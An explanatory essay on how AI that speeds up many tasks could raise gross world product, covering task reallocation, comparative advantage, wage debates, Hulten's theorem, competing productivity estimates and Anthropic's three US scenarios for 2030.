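# Can AI That Is Faster Than Humans at Many Tasks Substantially Raise Gross World Product?

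## What would it mean for AI to raise world output by automating tasks?

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all final goods and services the world produces in a year. It is the sum of every country's gross domestic product (GDP), the same measure for a single country. "Final" means sold to the end user, so a loaf of bread counts but the flour in it isn't counted separately. Economists adjust for inflation when comparing years, so growth means more or better output, not just higher prices.

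Artificial intelligence (AI) could raise gross world product by taking over tasks. At the end of 2026, AI systems do many tasks faster and more cheaply than people, and do others badly or not at all. If software takes over much of the coding and form-filling, and people spend the hours they save on nursing and building, the world may produce more without AI fully automating any job.

### A nurse's day

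Economists who study automation usually look at tasks before jobs. A task is a unit of work, such as reviewing a contract or bathing a patient, and a job is a bundle of tasks. *What will our economic future look like?*, the AI company Anthropic's September 2026 guide to its model of the US economy, gives the example of a nurse, whose tasks include doing rounds, drawing blood, triaging new patients, charting vital signs and ordering supplies.

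Automation means that a machine does a task that a person used to do. On a hospital ward, AI might chart vital signs or order supplies. Augmentation means that a person still does the task but does it faster or better with AI, as when a nurse uses it to draft discharge instructions or plan the shift. AI leaves some tasks unchanged (it can't bathe a patient) and creates others, such as checking how well the software triages patients. The line between automation and augmentation depends partly on how finely one divides the work into tasks. AI that drafts discharge instructions augments the nurse's task of writing them, but it automates the typing of the first draft if that counts as a separate task.

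GDP measures the care that a hospital provides, and a finished chart is an input to that care. Automated charting therefore adds to output only if nurses use the time it saves to provide more or better care, or to do useful work elsewhere.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to the combined quantity of labour and capital used to produce it. If a hospital ward treats more patients with the same nurses, beds and computers, its TFP has risen. If the increase comes only from buying more equipment for each nurse, economists call this capital deepening, and TFP may not have changed. AI can raise output in both ways, since it changes how much people get done in an hour and also requires many data centres.

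The labour share is the fraction of total income that goes to workers, calculated as the wage times the quantity of labour, divided by output (Trammell and Korinek 2023, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the economic theory). Anthropic estimates that about 60 cents of each dollar of US income now goes to workers and 40 to owners of capital. In the most extreme of its scenarios, the US economy of 2030 is 32.4 percent larger than it would be without AI, but the labour share falls to 45.2 percent. Workers as a group would then receive about 0.6 of what the economy would have produced without AI (1.324 × 0.452), so despite the large rise in output, their total pay would be about what they would have received without AI.

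### How fast the world economy grows now

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year at market exchange rates, and the United States accounts for about a quarter of it. The usual source for world growth figures is the *World Economic Outlook* (2026), which the International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes twice a year. In the October edition, the IMF forecasts that growth will slow from 3.5 percent in 2025 to 3.1 percent in 2026 as war pushes up energy prices, according to Al-Monitor's *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook* (2026). *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (后, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, puts 2026 growth at 2.1 percent in advanced economies and 3.7 percent in emerging and developing ones. The IMF expects world growth to recover to 3.4 percent in 2027. Current growth is therefore roughly 3 percent a year.

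Averaged over long periods, output per person in the industrial countries has grown at a nearly constant rate for about two centuries. Across the whole world and the past five centuries, however, the growth rate has clearly risen as one country after another industrialised. Trammell and Korinek do not treat either pattern as a reliable forecast, but they conclude that growth need not be steady.

### A higher level or a higher growth rate

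People who argue about AI and growth often misunderstand each other because some mean a rise in the level of output and others mean a rise in its growth rate.

Suppose AI makes the world economy 3 percent larger in ten years than it would otherwise have been, and adds nothing after that. Annual growth averages about 3.3 percent over the decade instead of 3 percent, then returns to 3 percent. The world keeps the extra output, which is about $3.6 trillion a year at the economy's current size, but the percentage gain stops growing. Now suppose AI instead raises annual growth from 3 percent to 6 percent and keeps it there. The economy is then about a third larger after ten years than it would have been without AI, and about 2.4 times as large after thirty.

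| Path of world output | Years to double | Size after 10 years (today = 1) | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent a year, no effect from AI | 23 | 1.34 | 2.43 |
| 3 percent a year, plus a one-time gain of 3 percent in the first decade | 22 | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| 6 percent a year | 12 | 1.79 | 5.74 |
| 10 percent a year | 7 | 2.59 | 17.4 |

The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, and then working out the growth rate this implies. If output multiplies by M over n years, the yearly growth rate is M to the power 1/n, minus one. Doubling in 15 years requires growth of 4.7 percent a year. Growing tenfold in 15 years requires 16.6 percent, and another 15 years at that pace would make the economy a hundred times its present size by the 2050s. Moll and Imas suspect that most people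 would name much lower growth rates if they approached the question this way. That seems right, because 17 percent growth sounds like a very good year in a fast-growing country, and the rate alone doesn't make the hundredfold increase obvious.

They add that growth won't speed up immediately, so it has to be faster in later years to make up for the slow start. If the world economy grows at 3 percent a year for the first five years, it has to grow at about 5.6 percent a year for the next ten to double within 15 years.

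The baseline of about 2 percent annual growth is typical of advanced economies but too low for the world. Without AI, a rich country's economy growing at 2 percent would be 35 percent larger after 15 years, while a world economy growing at 3 percent would be 56 percent larger. A doubling in 15 years would therefore be a bigger break with the past for the United States than for the world.

### What counts as "substantially"

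Three benchmarks cover most of what people mean when they say that AI will raise output substantially.

The lowest benchmark is a gain of a few percent over a decade. This would raise the level of output, but it would be hard to see as it happened, because the extra 0.3 percentage points a year in the example above is less than the slowdown that the IMF reports between 2025 and 2026. Doubling the growth rate would be much harder, since world growth would have to rise from about 3 percent a year to about 6 and stay there. The highest benchmark is growth above ten percent a year, which some leaders of AI companies predict. Published estimates range from below the lowest benchmark to above the highest.

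Anthropic's three scenarios for the United States fall close to these marks, though they extend only to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI has about the same effect as the internet did, and GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI. In the substantial scenario, GDP is 8.3 percent higher and the economy grows at twice its normal rate. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent a year. These are worked-out assumptions, not forecasts, and they come from a company that sells AI. Some of the economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

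Public expectations lean towards the middle. When Anthropic surveyed more than 10,000 Americans in August 2026 about what AI can do and how widely people will use it, the typical answers implied that GDP would be about 10 percent higher by 2030 than without AI. About one in ten respondents gave answers that fit the extreme scenario. The survey measures expectations, which matter for investment and politics, but it can't establish how AI will affect output.

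### What AI does well and badly at the end of 2026

The best-known measure of AI ability is the 50 percent time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is the time humans need to complete software tasks that an AI solves half the time (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). A horizon of five hours means that the AI has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person five hours, regardless of how long the AI takes.

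By this measure, progress has been very fast. In January 2026 the leading model had a horizon of about five hours, and a successor released two and a half months after it reached about twelve (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measure with much longer tasks (2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Recent models can finish tasks that take a person "about a work week", and this length keeps doubling about every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, so the week is a rough figure. Even so, an AI system can now often finish in one go a programming task that an employer would have scheduled over several days.

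The trend is more reliable than any single estimate in it. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that the twelve-hour estimate had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few tasks long enough to separate the best models. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for error in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian finds that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

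For a question about world output, the choice of tasks matters more than the statistics. METR (2026) describes its earlier test set as covering the skills that research and software engineering require. Those skills are a small part of what people do for a living, and they are where AI is strongest. Developers improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model when it succeeds. The method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in code and mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) points out that it is much harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear.

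AI models have fallen short on open-ended work. METR asked models to design new tests of AI that its own researchers could use, and the staff judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving. Faisal reports that one recent model was "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it. But METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so the pace of improvement is uncertain. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees.

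Even inside AI companies, AI models appear to do worse on ordinary work than on tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI to estimate the length of task their models complete 80 percent of the time. Faisal reports the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates that extend METR's chart to the same success rate were 33 and 41 times higher. Naam is an investor arguing for a position, and comparing messy office work with a tidy test requires considerable adjustment, but adjustment alone seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

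The limit on automation is clearer for physical work, because even a better chatbot cannot lay a cable or turn a patient in bed. Anthropic's model leaves out highly capable robots, and 37.8 percent of US workers in it are outside knowledge work, in occupations such as nurse and electrician that AI affects much less. Such work makes up a large part of any economy's output.

AI is extremely fast at some tasks and of little use at others, but output depends on both. Suppose software charts a patient's vital signs in one second, where a nurse took ten minutes. Charting is 600 times faster, but the ward does not care for 600 times as many patients. The software frees ten minutes of the nurse's time, and how much that adds to the ward's output depends on what the nurse does next and on everything else the ward still needs. How much does speeding up some tasks raise total output?

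## How does output rise when people move to the tasks AI does poorly?

Reallocation is economists' term for shifting working time from tasks that AI takes over, such as a nurse's charting, to tasks that remain. In a simple example, this shift accounts for the whole gain in output.

### One product, two tasks

Suppose a product needs one unit of task A and one unit of task B, and a worker can make one unit of either in an hour. A business with 100 hours of labor puts 50 into each task and makes 50 products.

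AI then makes workers ten times faster at A. Each product now takes six minutes of A and an hour of B, or 1.1 hours, so 100 hours yield 91 products. To make that many, the business must shift 41 of the 50 hours its workers used to spend on A to B, leaving 9 hours for A. If AI does A by itself at negligible cost, all 100 hours can go into B and the business makes 100 products.

If the A workers can't do B, output stays at 50 products, because the business still has only 50 hours of B no matter how much of A it can do. If half of the A workers can learn B, output rises to 75.

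The gain also depends on how much time A took to begin with. If A took only 10 percent of the hours, full automation lets the business put 100 hours into B instead of 90, and output rises by 11 percent.

The example assumes that A and B must be combined in a fixed ratio. A real business can often use somewhat more of A to make up for less of B, so its output may rise a little even if nobody changes tasks. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily it can replace one with the other.

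Farming went through a similar change. In the 18th century, 80 to 90 percent of American workers farmed, and fewer than 2 percent do now, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026). Machines plant and harvest corn, while people stock supermarket shelves, change flat tyres on trucks and do many jobs unrelated to food. Real income per worker is about 25 times what it was. However, that change took two centuries, and workers may have less time to adjust to AI.

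### When AI is better at both tasks

In the example so far, AI has been good at task A and useless at task B. Even if AI is better than people at both, people can still raise output as long as there isn't enough AI to do everything.

A producer has an absolute advantage at a task if it makes more per hour than others do. It has a comparative advantage if it gives up less other output than they do for each unit it makes. Suppose an hour of AI time makes 10 units of A or 2 units of B, while an hour of human work makes 1 unit of either. AI has the absolute advantage at both tasks. But AI gives up 5 units of A for each unit of B it makes, while a person gives up only 1. People therefore have the comparative advantage at B, although they are only half as fast as AI at it.

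Suppose there are 10 AI hours and 100 human hours. If AI and people each do both tasks separately, people make 50 products. AI needs 0.6 hours per product (0.1 for A and 0.5 for B), so it makes about 17, for a total of about 67. If AI does only A and people do only B, they make 100 units of each, enough for 100 products. Output is about 50% higher, even though neither AI nor people work faster.

With 1,000 AI hours, AI could make 1,667 products alone. People still do best at B, but they can supply only 100 units of it, so AI makes the rest. Together, people and AI make 1,750 products.

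| AI hours | AI alone | With 100 human hours, working apart | With 100 human hours, specialised | Added by people | Share of output added by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 | 67 | 100 | 83 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 1,667 | 1,717 | 1,750 | 83 | 4.8% |
| 10,000 | 16,667 | 16,717 | 16,750 | 83 | 0.5% |

People add 83 products in every row, so their work is as useful with 10,000 AI hours as with 10, but it becomes a tiny share of the total.

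The blogger Noah Smith (2024) gives an example in dollars in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Suppose a certain amount of computing power can do $1,000 worth of doctoring or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, while a human doctor can do $200 worth of doctoring in the same time. The AI is five times as productive as the human at doctoring. But using the AI as an engineer and the human as a doctor yields $2,200, while using the AI as a doctor yields $1,000 plus whatever the human can earn elsewhere. Total output is therefore higher with the human as the doctor, unless the human could earn more than $1,200 doing something else in that time.

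### Which tasks go to machines

Nobody has to plan this division of labour, because businesses looking for the cheapest method arrive at it through prices. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, write the rule as follows. A business uses capital, which includes AI, for a task when

ψₖ / ψₗ ≥ r / w

Here ψₖ is how much of the task a unit of capital can do, ψₗ is how much a unit of labour can do, r is the cost of renting a unit of capital, and w is the wage. Capital does the task when its productivity relative to labour's exceeds its rental cost relative to the wage.

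Suppose an hour of AI rents for $60 and an hour of human work costs $20. AI is then cheaper only at tasks where it is more than three times as productive as a person. If it is ten times as productive at task A and twice as productive at task B, AI does A and people do B. If the rent falls to $30, AI needs to be only more than 1.5 times as productive, so it becomes cheaper at both tasks. People can then keep B only if their wage falls to $15. Whether that makes them poorer depends on how the price of the product has changed.

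The rule treats each task separately, but tasks often come in sequence. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models a job as a series of steps and proves that AI can end up doing a step even when people have the comparative advantage in it, however large, if the steps on either side suit AI well enough. For example, a lawyer might be better than the software at one clause in the middle of a contract, but stopping the software for that clause and then handing the work back could cost more than it saves. People may therefore keep fewer tasks than a list of those AI does badly would suggest.

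Physical work is the largest group of tasks that AI does poorly. Moravec's paradox, which the roboticist Hans Moravec described in the 1980s, is that perception and movement, which people find effortless, take far more computation than mathematics and logic, which people find hard. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) collects estimates that skilled robotic movement needs between a hundred and ten million times as much computing power as reasoning does.

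Bara then considers an economy in which cognitive and physical work matter equally and compute grows by about 22 percent a year. There is enough compute to automate the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92. In the eighty years between, people do the physical work and earn half of all income. The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. If compute doubled every year, people would do the physical work for only 27 years, and better robotics software would shorten that further.

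*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds work whose quality is hard to measure, including checking AI's output. The paper calls the human advantage in such work "strictly provisional" because AI also improves the tools for measuring quality, and once people can measure how well a task is done, developers can train AI to do it.

### Would people keep useful work if AI were better at everything?

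Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do any work a person can. Smith argues in an essay that people could keep plentiful, well-paid jobs even if AGI is built. He reasons that compute will always be limited, so its owners will use it for the most valuable work and leave the rest to people. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had called this outcome possible, and that it depends on AI facing limits that people don't.

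Many readers didn't accept Smith's argument. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a direct reply to Smith, objects that the theory depends on simplifying assumptions that fail once AI is strong enough. In *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dillon grants that people would always have a comparative advantage at something, but points out that this settles only who should do which task, not what anyone gets paid. A commenter said that comparative advantage would not meaningfully apply, since AI could make better things for itself than people could offer in return. The reply in the thread was that it applies in practically every case but hardly matters, because wages can go to zero anyway.

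That answer is right about the theory. In every row of the table above, people have a comparative advantage at B, and output is higher when they work on B. Most of the disagreement is about what people earn, which is a separate question.

#### What an hour of work would be worth

In a competitive market, an hour of work earns roughly what it adds to output. In the example, an hour of human work adds half a product without AI and 0.83 of a product with 1,000 AI hours, so people could be better off even as their share of output falls below 5 percent.

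Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives this more generally for an economy in which compute keeps growing and can do all the work that growth depends on. Output then approaches

Y = A × (Q + c × H)

where Q is the amount of AI time, H is the number of human hours, c is the AI time that one human hour saves in its best use, and A is the output from one unit of AI time. In the example, a person who spends an hour on B saves half an AI hour, and each AI hour makes 1.667 products, so output is 1.667 × (1,000 + 0.5 × 100) = 1,750. Wages settle at A × c, the value of the AI time that a worker saves. As Q grows without limit, the share of income that goes to workers approaches zero.

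Restrepo also shows that the average wage in such an economy is at least as high as it was before AGI. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI, each of them would produce the old wage. This move can't raise total output if the economy already uses everyone in the best possible way, so each of them must have been producing at least the old wage before leaving. The proof covers only the average, so people whose skills AI can replace cheaply may earn less than they used to.

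Using the same model, Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* reaches the gloomier conclusion that the floor under wages falls if compute becomes cheap enough. That is true of wages measured in compute, but products get cheaper too. Suppose AI becomes twice as fast at both tasks. An hour of human work then saves only a quarter of an AI hour, but each AI hour makes twice as many products, so the human hour is still worth 0.83 of a product.

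It also stays at 0.83 however rich the economy becomes, which counts against Smith's suggestion that people in a vastly richer society might happily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. Fees like that are plausible if AI can't do the appointment at all, but if it can, the cost of using AI limits what a human doctor can charge.

#### When people and AI need the same resources

Restrepo's imaginary zone works only if the workers there have the land, energy and machines they need to produce. In his model, output comes from work alone, but in reality both workers and AI need these inputs.

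In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) treats AGI as an enormous increase in the supply of labour and asks what happens if other inputs can't grow as fast. Output in his model is A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, where L is human and AI labour, K is capital, W is land and the three exponents sum to 1.

Suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. If AGI makes the supply of labour ten times as large and nothing else changes, wages fall by about 60 percent. If capital also grows tenfold and only land stays fixed, they fall by about 21 percent, and a 26 percent improvement in technology would cancel that out. Wages therefore depend on whether technology improves fast enough to offset the scarcity of other inputs. Barnett expects it to keep up for many years but eventually fall short, because physics limits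 how far technology can improve. He guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He adds that people could still live well on dividends or government support.

Smith accepts the danger and uses horses to illustrate it. Horses kept their comparative advantage at pulling things after the car arrived, but they took up city land and human attention that had become worth more in other uses. Dillon notes that Europe now has 90 percent fewer horses than in 1890. Smith thinks people would compete with AI for energy, and he favours laws that stop data centres from taking too much of it. He adds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, which suggests that chips may limit AI before energy does.

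Maxwell Tabarrok gives the most developed optimistic reply in *AGI will not make labor worthless*. He argues that over the past three centuries, population growth and better transport have put ordinary workers into competition with millions of people who were better than them at every task, yet the ordinary workers' incomes rose. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a brilliant person costs at least as much to feed as an ordinary one, while an AI may cost less to run. In the forum discussion of the essay, critics replied that human work becomes nearly worthless once running an AI costs less than keeping a person alive, since the resources that support the person could run more AI instead. Tabarrok concedes that his case isn't a mathematical deduction.

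#### When people cost more than they add

According to *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), even with plenty of land and energy, the wage must be low enough for employers to hire people, given how productive they are compared with AI and what compute costs. It must also be high enough for workers to prefer the job to their alternatives. In the paper's example, an employer can pay at most 0.83 of a product for an hour of work. People who can do better by staying at home or growing their own food won't take the job.

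Supervising people can take more AI time than their work saves. An hour of human work on B saves half an AI hour, so employing people lowers output if AI spends more than half an hour per human hour explaining the task, waiting and correcting mistakes. If supervision takes 0.6 AI hours per human hour, 1,000 AI hours and 100 human hours make 1,650 products, 17 fewer than AI would make alone.

#### Work that people want from other people

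People may also keep some tasks for reasons other than cost. Some buyers care how a good or service is produced as well as what it does. They want a hand-tailored suit, or care at a deathbed from a nurse who can feel emotion. Chess programs have beaten every human player for decades, but people still pay to watch grandmasters. Many people also think, on moral grounds, that a human ought to pass a prison sentence or decide to fire a weapon, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes.

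Neither reason is sure to last. Tastes change, and a patient who prefers a human doctor may lose that preference once the software is clearly better. The moral objection lasts only if it doesn't depend on results. Someone who wants a human judge because human judges explain their reasons better will have no objection left when software explains them better. Restrepo doubts that such work could support many people anyway. He argues that even if everyone valued some form of art without limit, the growing wages would go to a select few.

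The dispute matters less for gross world product than you might expect from how heated it is. If AI becomes both abundant and able to do everything, output is enormous whether people work or not, and the dispute is mainly about who gets that output. At the end of 2026, AI still can't do much of the work the economy needs, so the situation is closer to the first example than to the last row of the table, and how many people move, and how quickly, has a large effect on output.

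### How people get from one kind of work to another

In the examples, workers move from A to B instantly. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind Anthropic's three scenarios, models the move as a slow search for a new job. Workers start either in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which AI affects directly, or in other occupations, such as construction, driving and personal care.

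As AI takes over cognitive tasks, employers need fewer cognitive workers. Wages in that group fall too slowly to prevent layoffs. Meanwhile, the growing economy needs more of the work that AI can't do, so employers advertise jobs and raise pay in that group. Laid-off workers look for jobs in both groups but are much less likely to get one in the group that is new to them. In the years before the pandemic, only about one in seven unemployed people who found a job changed groups. To match this, Korinek and colleagues count an hour spent looking for work in the other group as only 17 percent as effective as an hour spent looking in one's own. They lower this to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one, because they assume moving gets harder when many people try it at once.

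| Start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in all other occupations compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

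In the substantial scenario, the other group gains about two jobs for every three that the cognitive group loses. In the extreme scenario, it gains fewer than two for every five lost, even though its wages are a third higher than they would have been. Faster AI displaces more people and leaves a larger fraction of them out of work. These figures follow from the economists' assumptions about how hard it is to change occupation, which nobody can yet measure for AI because it hasn't displaced enough workers.

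Threshing machines quickly took away English farm labourers' winter work, and in the Captain Swing riots of 1830 the labourers smashed the machines and burned buildings. AI Frontiers recounts that areas with more work of other kinds had few or no riots.

The model assumes that everyone has the same abilities, so a software engineer who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's full wage from the first day. In practice, displaced workers who find new jobs lose 10 to 20 percent of their pay, and the losses are concentrated among those who change occupation. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* similarly objects that optimistic forecasts tend to assume most workers have unwritten strategic knowledge that complements AI. Many don't, and the remaining tasks may call for skills they would need years to learn.

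AI could also make the move easier by lowering the skill a task requires. Althoff and Reichardt (2025), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, call this simplification. They followed the careers of Americans in a long-running survey to estimate how five kinds of skill (manual, social, mathematical, technical and verbal) affect pay in different occupations, how fast people learn on the job and how hard it is to switch occupations. They then asked language models to rate how AI would change each task.

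Althoff and Reichardt estimate that AI raises average wages by 24 percent. Workers in the bottom half of the wage distribution gain more than 40 percent, and those at the top gain almost nothing, because simplification lets more people compete for jobs that used to require rare skills. Architects and engineers earn less, but occupations whose pay falls typically gain workers. The estimates depend on the accuracy of language models' ratings, which agreed reasonably well with those of human experts. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the occupations they expect to benefit have taken a growing share of total pay, but by the middle of 2025 only about 8 percent of the predicted long-run change had happened.

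## How are savings on single tasks converted into growth for a whole economy?

The examples in the previous section had one product and two tasks. A national economy has thousands of tasks, and nobody can follow every freed hour to its next use. Many economists who estimate AI's effect on output therefore rely on a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. To apply it, they need to know only how much the economy spends on each task and how much cheaper AI makes that task.

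### Hulten's theorem

A task's cost share is the fraction of total spending that goes to it. By Hulten's theorem, the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) is roughly the sum, over all tasks, of each task's cost share times its cost saving:

TFP gain ≈ (s₁ × c₁) + (s₂ × c₂) + (s₃ × c₃) + …

When AI makes a task cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by the task's share of costs multiplied by the percentage saved. Suppose an economy spends 2 percent of its income on reviewing contracts, and AI makes a review 30 percent cheaper. TFP rises by 0.02 × 0.30, or 0.6 percent. If AI also makes bookkeeping 10 percent cheaper, and bookkeeping takes 3 percent of income, that adds another 0.3 percent.

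The formula gives the same result wherever the lawyers' freed hours go. In an efficient market, an hour of a given worker's time is worth about the same in every use, because otherwise someone would already have moved it. The freed hours therefore produce about as much value as before. It also makes no difference whether AI automates the review or helps a lawyer do it faster because, as Korinek and colleagues point out, only the fall in cost enters the formula.

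The theorem holds only if markets are efficient and changes are small. If the lawyers stay unemployed, part of the saving never becomes output. The changes have to be small because cost shares shift as tasks get cheaper. If workers in the business that needs one hour of task A and one hour of task B for each product become 10 percent faster at A, the formula gives a gain of 4.9 percent, close to the true gain of 4.8 percent. If they become ten times faster, the formula gives more than a tripling of output, but output rises by only 82 percent because every product still needs an hour of B.

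These figures use natural logarithms, which economists prefer because successive savings can then be added together. A log saving of 0.45 means that a task costs 36 percent less, or that the same spending buys 57 percent more of it. For small savings, the log and the percentage are nearly equal.

### Two economists' answers, ten times apart

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) applies the theorem to the next ten years. It multiplies four factors: the share of GDP in tasks that AI could affect, the share of those tasks where using it is profitable, the average saving on labour costs, and labour's share of the cost of such tasks. The last factor is needed because experiments measure savings in working time, but tasks also use buildings and equipment.

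0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

TFP is therefore 0.66 percent higher after ten years, a gain of about 0.07 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

Their gain is 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. If the whole world achieved the same gain, 0.66 percent would be worth about $0.8 trillion a year at the world economy's current size, and 6.8 percent about $8 trillion.

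*Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator from the MIT Stone Center, lists the inputs side by side. The last column below shows how Acemoglu's estimate changes when a single input is replaced with Aghion and Bunel's value.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's gain with only this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
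| Share of exposed tasks in which AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Average saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labour share in exposed tasks | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 | |

The share of exposed tasks accounts for more of the gap than any other input, but less than half of it. Aghion and Bunel chose a higher number for every input, and the differences multiply.

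#### How many tasks AI can affect

Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from Eloundou and colleagues (2023), who counted work as exposed if a language model could significantly cut the time it takes. Gmyrek and colleagues (2023), who also went through occupations task by task, found 18.5 percent in advanced countries. Aghion and Bunel use 60 percent, from a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023) that looked at the abilities a job requires instead of its tasks. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that this is a share of tasks, not of GDP, and assume the two are similar.

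Sixty percent seems high for this calculation. Cognitive occupations employ 62.4 percent of US workers, so the figure implies that AI would reach nearly all of their work. It could, but Aghion and Bunel multiply the figure by savings from experiments on tasks that suited AI well, and the average saving across such a wide range of work would probably be lower.

#### How often using AI pays

For the second input, Acemoglu relies on Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who studied computer vision, the use of software to interpret images. They found that, at the costs of the time, AI would be worth adopting in only 23 percent of the vision tasks it could do in US firms.

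Aghion and Bunel object that applying this figure for ten years assumes that AI gets no cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues themselves project that the share would reach about 50 percent within ten years if the cost of AI fell by 22 percent a year, as the cost of computing recently had, and about 80 percent if it halved every year. Aghion and Bunel add that AI had progressed more slowly in computer vision than in understanding speech and handwriting, so even these projections may be too low for AI in general. Their objection is convincing, because a decade without any fall in the cost of AI is the hardest of Acemoglu's assumptions to defend.

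#### How much AI saves

The estimates of savings come from experiments on particular groups of workers. Acemoglu averages a 14 percent gain for customer service staff and a 40 percent gain for analysts. He leaves out a 56 percent gain for programmers because the task in that experiment was too narrow. Aghion and Bunel include the programmers and use 25 percent for customer service, since the gain there grew as staff got used to the software. Their average is 40 percent.

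Acemoglu thinks even his own estimate may be too high. The early experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn and have clear measures of success, but some of the later gains will have to come from work where success depends on context and is hard to measure. Allowing for this lowers his estimate to less than 0.53 percent.

#### What the formula leaves out

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects less to Acemoglu's inputs than to his scope. It argues that he claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but sets aside the most important ones before he starts calculating. Acemoglu does say that his result holds as long as AI works through savings on tasks. Aghion and Bunel accept the same limit and say that their estimate may be a lower bound because AI can also help to produce new ideas. They also warn that growth could be lower than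 they estimate, because the few large firms that already dominate the supply of data and computing power could keep out new companies that would otherwise spread the gains.

Aghion and Bunel also made an estimate without information about tasks, by comparing AI with earlier technologies. In Europe, labour productivity (output per hour of work) grew 1.3 percentage points a year faster in the 1920s, when electricity spread through factories, than before the First World War. In the United States, it grew 0.8 points a year faster from 1996 to 2007, as computers and the internet spread, than in the preceding decade. If AI is comparable, it should add between 0.8 and 1.3 points a year to productivity growth. Both accelerations ended, and Aghion and Bunel expect AI to stop adding to growth once every business has adopted it, though output will stay at its higher level.

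They get 0.07 points a year with the lowest published value for each input and 1.24 with the highest. This eighteenfold range comes from varying only three of the formula's four numbers.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues use the theorem for Anthropic's three scenarios. Their version is

TFP gain ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

The 0.6 is the labour share. Affected tasks, m, are the fraction of the economy's work that AI can do or help with. Diffusion, d, is the fraction of that work for which people actually use AI, and a is the log saving each time they do.

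| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected tasks (m) | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion (d) | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Work done with AI (m × d) | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Log saving (a) | 0.30–0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| The same saving as a fall in cost | 26–36% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| TFP gain by the formula | | 0.7% | 3.2% | 14.4% |
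| TFP gain in the full model | | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |

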